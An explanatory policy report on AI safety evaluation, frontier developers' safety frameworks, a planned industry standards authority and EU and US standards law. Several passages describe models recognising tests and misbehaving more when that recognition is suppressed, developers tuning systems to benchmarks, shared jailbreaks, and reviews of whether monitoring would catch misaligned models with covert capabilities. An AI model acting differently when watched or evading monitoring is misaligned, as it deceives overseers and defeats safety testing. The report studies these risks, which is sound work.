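The evaluators are the largest known source of error in AILuminate. Ghosh and colleagues designed them to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. The paper argues that these errors affect grades much less than they otherwise would, because the evaluators make the same mistakes on the reference system.

That is only partly true. Let p be the true share of unsafe answers, m the share of those that the evaluators miss, and w the share of safe answers that they wrongly flag. The measured score is then p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w. The table uses invented values of 5% for m and 4% for w.

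| System | True score | True ratio | Deserved grade | Measured score | Measured ratio | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer system | 1% | 0.2 | Very Good | 4.9% | 0.57 | Good |
| Reference | 5% | 1 | Good | 8.6% | 1 | Good |
| Less safe system | 15% | 3 | Poor | 17.7% | 2.1 | Fair |

False alarms add a similar amount to every score, which pulls the ratios towards 1, so both systems are graded closer to Good than they should be. A system that never gave an unsafe answer would still score 4% and miss the top grade. No system can reliably earn Excellent until the evaluators wrongly flag fewer than one safe answer in 1,000, so the absence of Excellent grades doesn't by itself show that every chatbot is unsafe.

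Leaks are a different problem, because a model that has seen a test in training may score well without being any better. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new questions to match a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and some models' accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points. The best models of the time showed little sign of this, so leaks don't explain every high score. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret and others in reserve, but anyone testing a model through its developer's servers has to send the prompts there. A reliability questionnaire in Ghosh and colleagues' paper lists this among the ways the benchmark could fail. If MLCommons finds that a developer has tuned a system to the test, it can permanently ban that system from the benchmark.

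The companies being tested also help run the test. People from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in MLCommons' working group on risk and reliability. These companies' expertise is hard to replace, and keeping the prompts and evaluators secret limits what the companies could exploit. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the evaluators.

A model can recognise that it is being tested even if the test's prompts have been kept secret. For a 2025 paper, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recognising a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test that year, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.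 A model may therefore behave better in an obviously artificial test than it does elsewhere, and AILuminate's prompts are artificial by design.

The MLCommons tests stop after one exchange. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) that single-turn results did not predict how models held up over longer conversations. An early study that MLCommons supported found that adapting prompts to a particular model raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons did not use prompts recorded from real users, partly because privacy concerns make them hard to obtain. It warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power": they can reveal weaknesses but can't show that a system is safe.

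Even an accurate test of a model can miss problems that arise when people use it. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Those using the models often left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. The models were from 2024, and newer chatbots may ask better questions, but a company selling one for health advice could find out only by testing it with patients.

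## Frontier developers' shared safety practices and their planned standards authority

AILuminate grades a chatbot's answers to hazardous requests, but it can't establish whether a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or what the developer should do if so. The companies that build the most capable models address those questions in rules they write themselves, and they compare methods through the Frontier Model Forum. Three of them now want a new body to turn those rules into common standards.

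### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a member-supported non-profit. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum's operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, which is enough to pay a small staff but not to test models extensively.

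It has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. It focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Bias and explainability are largely outside its work.

Most of the research money comes through the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023 with $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One early grant helped the non-profit SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, many with photographs or microscope images. A model that does well on the test has practical knowledge that an attacker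 might otherwise lack.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five technical reports and 18 shorter briefs published by the end of July 2026. The first technical report, from April 2025, covers capability assessments, which test whether a model has a dangerous ability. Evaluators have to try hard to elicit the ability, using good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. According to the June 2025 report on mitigations, a developer can respond to such an ability by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, or limiting who gets access. Later reports cover outside assessments and cyber risks.

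These reports describe what member companies do and where practice is still changing. They don't contain requirements in the ISO sense, so no auditor could certify a developer against them.

### What the members tell each other

In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as a working jailbreak; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

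The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged all three, including collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both ask. It says the exchanges have supported companies' efforts to make their models safer, but it doesn't give a count of them or an example of a safeguard that changed because of them. Some secrecy is unavoidable because attackers can use a published jailbreak, but a yearly count would reveal little to attackers and would let outsiders judge whether companies use the channel much.

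The channel is also separate from incident reporting. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum says companies typically send incident reports to an authority within a set time after an event. Forum members share information voluntarily and mostly with each other, so a regulator may not be told. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June that he joined because trusted channels would become necessary to carry information from industry to the public and policymakers. So far the Forum has developed the private channel between companies more fully than the one to the public and policymakers.

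Its next step is a trial with frontier developers that are not members. This would close a gap, because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working on a member's model can try it on a nonmember's.

### The parts of a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and for responding to the results. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 published frameworks in April 2025. In some places, these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Three US states, including California, had passed laws on them by August 2026, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something similar.

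Most frameworks have the same parts:

- risk domains, usually CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and often AI that automates AI research
- capability thresholds, which describe the ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection
- tests of whether a model has reached a threshold or is getting close
- safeguards against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights, the files that someone would need to run it elsewhere
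- decision rules on who approves a release, who checks that decision, and when the company must hold a model back

Testing is harder than the list suggests. Suppose making a certain weapon takes five stages and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raised the chance at every stage to 70%, the novice would succeed 17% of the time, more than five times as often. An evaluator who measured only one stage would see a rise from 50% to 70% and might call it modest. If the model helped at that stage alone, the overall chance would rise only to about 4%. The same test result can therefore mean very different things, and a developer needs to know about all five stages before it can interpret it. (The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent. A novice with the patience to finish one may well finish the next.)

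### Four companies' thresholds for biological weapons

Companies agree most about biology. The Forum's May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds describes an emerging consensus on a core threshold at which a model needs further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. The table paraphrases four frameworks as they stood in 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

| Framework | Threshold | Main response |
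|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use CBRN weapons | Stronger protection against misuse and theft |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Review of the safety case before release, and tighter security |
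| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | Ability to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Stop development |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worry that their models could help people make weapons they could not make unaided. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both applied stronger protections without waiting for proof that a model had reached the threshold requiring them. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

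The companies differ over what to compare the model with. OpenAI measured help against the tools available in 2021. Meta's word "uniquely" meant that help people could already get elsewhere counted for little. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task, and five succeed with 2021 tools, 20 with today's search engines and freely available models, and 30 with the new model. The new model makes success six times as likely as the 2021 tools do, but only one and a half times as likely as today's tools do.

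If the baseline moves with the market, five developers can each release a model slightly more helpful than the last and truthfully report a small increase, even though the total increase is large. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it could make a company withhold a model even when anyone can already download an equally helpful one. A shared standard could therefore require developers to report the increase over both baselines.

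The responses differ even more. Meta's framework called for stopping development at its highest risk level and withholding release at a lower one. OpenAI's allowed release once safeguards were good enough. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was open about commercial pressure here, but the clause makes its safety rules depend partly on its least careful competitor.

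Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) announced new versions of two, for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Revisions can help, since many early thresholds were vague. But outside review matters because a company that sets, interprets and can rewrite its own thresholds is assessing itself.

### What outside reviewers found

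METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done much of this reviewing. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such agents could start operating outside their developer's control. The four companies are easier to compare in one assessment than through their separate frameworks.

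METR has examined Anthropic most closely. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

The August risk report argued that catastrophic harm was unlikely to result from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. The argument had eight claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concerned how likely misalignment was and whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch it. The report also included an assessment of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's model.

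Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

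This result is more worrying than the headline agreement implies. An argument that rests on a model's limited ability stops holding when a more capable model arrives, and by October Anthropic was weeks from releasing one. The last finding also means that an outsider who read only the public report would have been too optimistic.

The review was limited because it was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR kept all its conclusions. A second review two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

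*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) questions whether METR can do this job. It points out that some METR staff have close social ties to AI companies and work in a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. METR discloses both facts. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The published reviews suggest that these ties haven't made METR lenient, but they don't address the objection about authority. Anthropic partly met that objection on 15 October by giving six METR staff access like an employee's and giving up the right to veto their reports (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). But it can still require narrow redactions, and METR still has access only with its consent.

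### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

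Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator.

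The federal plan then stalled. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google.

Later that month The Information, a technology news site, reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would write rules on how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and on how outside auditors become certified.

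The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* that the authority would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. The working group had not decided whether it should test models itself, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now does. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive.

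The resemblance to FINRA is weaker than the comparison suggests.

| | FINRA | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | SEC, which also approves most of its rules | None |
| Who must take part | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the US public | Nobody |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and bans from the industry | Not set out |
| Who does the checking | FINRA's own examiners | Outside auditors, and perhaps the authority |

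A developer could ignore the planned authority and keep selling its models unless a law or its customers required membership, whereas a broker that ignores FINRA can lose the right to do business.

The authority was still only a plan in early December. The US government has pursued its own agreement with developers. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force expects developers to have internal safety teams and outside evaluation partners in place by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing a deadline are unclear. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California officials proposed in November to place independent monitors inside AI companies. Both efforts overlap with the planned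 authority's work, so the authority may have to fit around rules that others have already made.

### Whether developers should regulate themselves

Speed is one reason to let frontier developers write standards. The Forum published its five technical reports within ten months, while EN 18286 took about three years from the European Commission's request to publication. The Forum's reports were easier to produce because they contain no requirements and needed no national votes. Even so, a three-year process would be too slow to set tests for models that developers replace every few months.

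Developers also have most of the people who know how to test frontier models, and they control access to the models. They can let a body they trust examine an unreleased model immediately, while a government may need a new law to get access. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in current regulation.

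Of the items on the same committee's list, an industry authority could help with independent checks on safety claims and with incident reporting. It could not easily supply another, the power to stop a company, because member companies could leave the authority.

Weak sanctions matter because a company may gain a lot by breaking a rule. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $300 million to a company, and the authority would detect the breach half the time. A fine would have to exceed $600 million to make the breach unprofitable. An authority whose harshest penalty was expulsion would deter the company only if customers, insurers or governments treated members differently from non-members. They might do so in time, as many buyers already do with security certificates, but the companies can't assume they will.

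Another concern is the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own evaluators. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare these companies with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses conflicts of interest by having more public members than industry members on its board, but critics fear that the public members can develop conflicts of their own over time.

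Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, would accept a FINRA-style body if its founders designed it well. Their main condition, which Duffy shares, is keeping three jobs separate. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil rights group, would do the evaluations.

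Their other conditions deal with ways the body could fail later:

- Companies would commit funding and model access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.
- Results would have three levels of secrecy: public ratings, findings for the developer alone, and classified details of dangerous abilities.
- Evaluators would have stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that the job did not become a step towards employment at a developer.
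- Allied governments and public interest groups would have seats from the start.

Separating the jobs is the strongest of these proposals because it doesn't rely on anyone's good character. A developer that helps to fund a common testing tool gains little power over the pass mark. But this separation requires neutral funding, and the article doesn't name a source. The reported plan for the Standards Authority has no such separation, since the companies that founded it would help to write the standards that apply to them.

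The article also recommends certifying companies' processes and continuous monitoring, on the grounds that a test of one model soon goes out of date. This is sensible, but it would have the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which doesn't show that a particular model is safe. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, the authority would need to test the model itself as well as check the company's processes.

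### Antitrust limits on joint safety work

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of a technical standard, but treat an agreement to limit output far more harshly. Joint safety work can fall anywhere between the two. Telling a rival about a jailbreak doesn't restrain trade, and agreeing on a common test probably helps customers. An agreement not to release stronger models before a set date looks much more like limiting output, even if everyone involved is worried about safety.

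On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The complaint is not about the Standards Authority, but the three companies planning the authority are all defendants, and a rule that made them wait 30 days for tests would also delay releases.

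The companies disagree about how much antitrust law hinders their cooperation on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The Forum has shared threat information since 2025 under procedures meant to ensure antitrust compliance. This supports Altman's view on sharing such information, but it is much weaker evidence that companies could agree on when to release models without antitrust risk. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

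Giving up federal oversight may have made this problem worse. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A private authority with no supervisor would lack that protection. A 2004 law limits the liability of standards organisations whose procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part.

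The authority's rules would also affect smaller developers and open-model companies. If three large firms wrote the rules for certifying auditors, they could, even unintentionally, make certification so expensive that only large firms could afford it. Open membership and published drafts would reduce that risk and make the authority easier to defend in court, but they would also reduce its speed, which is its main attraction.

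### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, published ten principles for AI. They came out of a meeting that King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland in September and the confidential talks that followed. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part.

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the principles, which include that AI must serve people and the environment, that it should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". LaCasse said it was unclear whether the principles are binding, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The principles carry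 no penalties, and no one is assigned to check whether companies follow them.

The principles are therefore public commitments, not a standard, and companies helped draft them without the ballots or public enquiries that a standards body requires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed them but argued that recent cyberattacks show companies can't go on acting as if they alone decide what happens.

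Some of the detailed recommendations could become part of a standard. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. Before an auditor could check whether a hospital complies, a committee would have to specify which decisions count, how soon someone must hear the appeal, and whether that person can overturn the result.

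"Prudence at the frontier" seems harder to violate, because a developer could cite the principle both when it delays a model and when it releases one. Anthropic's early warning threshold is also imprecise, but it was specific enough for METR to argue that the company's models might have crossed it.

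## How laws and regulators use the standards

The Dumfries House Principles carry no penalties, and neither does a standard until a law, regulator or contract attaches consequences to it. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and Asia attach these consequences in several ways without writing the technical rules themselves. A company can usually still ignore the standard, but it may then lose a legal defence or face a stricter inspection.

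| How the document gains force | Current example | Consequence of not following it |
|---|---|---|
| The law presumes that those who follow it comply | EN 18286 under the EU AI Act | The provider has to show compliance in its own way |
| A regulator accepts it as evidence | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The provider can expect more questions |
| Following it supports a legal defence | NIST's generative AI profile in Texas | The company loses one defence |
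| The law holds developers to their own published rules | Frontier safety frameworks under California's SB 53 | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Officials use it to assess registrations | GB/T 45654-2025 in China | The service may not get registered |
| The law makes it compulsory | GB 45438-2025 in China | The company breaks the law |
| Public bodies prefer products that have passed a check | High-impact AI in South Korea | The seller is less likely to win public contracts |

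### From a request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems.

The process begins when the European Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, which they can decline. CEN and CENELEC accepted the 2023 request for AI standards. That request relied on the proposal for the Act, and the Commission later replaced it with one that refers to the final law. The two bodies must report on progress every six months, including on how well small companies and civil society can take part.

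The European Commission then assesses each finished standard. It can hire outside consultants for this, but for AI it relies on its AI Office and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the reviewers' checklist requires a standard to agree with EU law without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. Its requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

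EN 18286 fits the last criterion awkwardly, because Article 17 of the Act itself regulates how a company works. The rule on arbitrary choices could cause more trouble for the remaining drafts. Under prEN 18283, two providers could choose different fairness measures and reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring tool. The Commission will have to decide whether a written justification is enough to keep such a choice from being arbitrary.

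If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only with publication. The European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard doesn't satisfy the law, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### What the citation of EN 18286 changed

The Official Journal cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The standard changes a provider's legal position under one article, although CEN-CENELEC greeted its publication in July with the words "This standard changes everything".

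Suppose an inspector doubts that the company selling the CV-ranking tool controls its suppliers properly. If the company designed its own procedure, it has to explain why the procedure meets Article 17, but if it followed the relevant clause of EN 18286, the inspector has to show why that wasn't enough.

Annex ZA of the standard matches parts of the Act to clauses of the standard, and the presumption covers only the parts matched to clauses the company followed. Article 17 lists 13 things that a quality management system must include, and one of them is the risk management system that Article 9 requires. CEN's October 2025 draft leaves the detailed method for risk management to prEN 18228. The company can therefore be presumed to organise its work properly without being presumed to have managed the tool's risks, tested its data or made it accurate.

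Under Article 17(4), a bank that follows the governance rules in EU financial law already fulfils most of the duty to have a quality management system. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system might therefore need EN 18286 mainly for those three subjects.

Citation can also determine whether a provider needs an outside audit. Article 43 lets providers of biometric systems check their own products only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the technical requirements. Otherwise a notified body has to check them. EN 18286 doesn't cover those technical requirements, so these providers can't assess their own systems until the other standards are in place.

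### The other requested standards

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Only one area has a cited standard so far.

| Area | Article of the AI Act | Document and stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286: published and cited |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228: draft, forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18283 on bias: draft in public enquiry; prEN 18284 on datasets: draft |
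| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1: draft, forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2: draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3: draft |
| Accuracy | 15 | In development, no longer part of the prEN 18229 series |
| Robustness | 15 | In development, no longer part of the prEN 18229 series |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282: draft, forecast for January 2027 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development in the working group that wrote EN 18286 |

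### How late standards moved the law

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards, but they missed that deadline. EN 18286 came out in July 2026, weeks before the duties for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August. Its citation came ten weeks after the August date.

By then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had changed the timetable. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, and moved the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A recital in the text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one of the reasons.

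Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates over the more flexible plan that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Under that plan, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. This would have given providers time to work with finished documents. But the start of the duties would also have depended on how fast a private committee worked, and many of its experts work for companies that the law regulates.

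The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard is published on 30 May 2027 as forecast and its assessment takes as long, providers will have about three months left before December. A further three-month delay would leave them none, and the transparency and human oversight standards were also still in draft. The CV company can start from the drafts, but it may have to redesign its logs or its recruiters' screens if the final text differs.

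The delay also hurts other people, such as job applicants, who will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against badly designed hiring tools. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

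### Common specifications

When standards are missing, the Commission can adopt a common specification, which is a set of technical rules that doesn't need a vote by the national standards bodies. Article 41 of the Act allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request for a standard, miss its deadline, don't follow it or produce a standard that doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable time.

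Following a common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. But a provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which puts more pressure on providers to follow it than a harmonised standard does. The Commission must repeal the specification once a harmonised standard on the same subject is cited in the Official Journal.

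In February 2026 the European Commission was not planning to write common specifications for the AI Act. It said it might fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write and would help a provider understand the law, but it carries no presumption of conformity, so the provider would still have to defend its choices in an inspection. Writing a specification would also require many of the same scarce experts the committee needs to finish the standards.

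### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The requested standards cover high-risk systems but not the general-purpose models that companies build them on. The EU uses a code of practice for those models. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025 and endorsed it in August.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form in which a provider records facts about its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. The copyright chapter covers matters such as obeying websites' machine-readable instructions not to copy their content. Both apply to general-purpose models broadly, but the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable ones, those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than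 10²⁵ computing operations.

Providers of these models agree to publish a summary of their safety framework if one is needed, and to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also agree to report serious incidents, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These commitments resemble those in the frontier developers' own frameworks, but providers send their frameworks and their reports on each model to a regulator.

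The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 of the code through its ordinary meaning, related law and purpose, then turns the result into a checklist. The commitment requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. In a large company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the executive in charge of a model might own it, a chief risk officer might monitor it, and internal auditors might check the work of all three. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

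Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act.

Meta must still comply with the Act, even though it refused to sign the code. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies. A provider that hasn't signed needs another adequate way to show this and can expect more requests for information. But following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, which the Commission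 describes as unique to harmonised standards. Providers could gain that presumption by following a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, if one appears.

### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly used existing documents as the basis for a legal defence or as a reference for company policies. The defence is narrower than the phrase "safe harbour" suggests.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as discriminate unlawfully or encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. The attorney general must also give any company 60 days to correct a violation before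 suing.

The defence matters less because the Texas law's prohibitions are narrow. A difference in outcomes between groups isn't enough to prove intent to discriminate, so the CV tool's selection rates of 50% and 20% would not by themselves put its maker in breach. The maker would need the defence only if there were other evidence of intent.

Colorado went further in 2024 with an AI Act that required companies using AI for decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care against discrimination and to run a risk management programme. The Act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as reference points, and a company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed either one. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, which starts in January 2027, mainly requires companies to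 tell people about automated decisions and give them a way to challenge the results. It drops the risk management requirement and the related defence, so a company that bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly to comply with the Colorado law no longer has that legal reason for having one.

Under Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act, anyone who deploys AI to control a critical infrastructure facility must write a risk management policy. They must consider NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar document when writing it.

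Supporters of these laws can argue that they reward useful work and give small companies a known target. But NIST's framework has no pass marks, so a judge would have little to measure "substantial" compliance against. The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so when the White House tells NIST to remove passages from its documents, it can change what counts as a defence in Texas without a vote in the state legislature.

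Courts can use standards even where no statute mentions them. In a negligence case, a company can offer its compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the judge doesn't have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI standard could also be out of date if its committee last revised it before a new kind of system appeared.

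### California's SB 53 and the federal talks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

California's law names no particular standard and doesn't require a developer to adopt one. But the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer says in its framework that it tests every new model by the methods in the Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessments, skipping those tests would break the law, even though the report itself contains no requirements. But a cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer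 to promise less.

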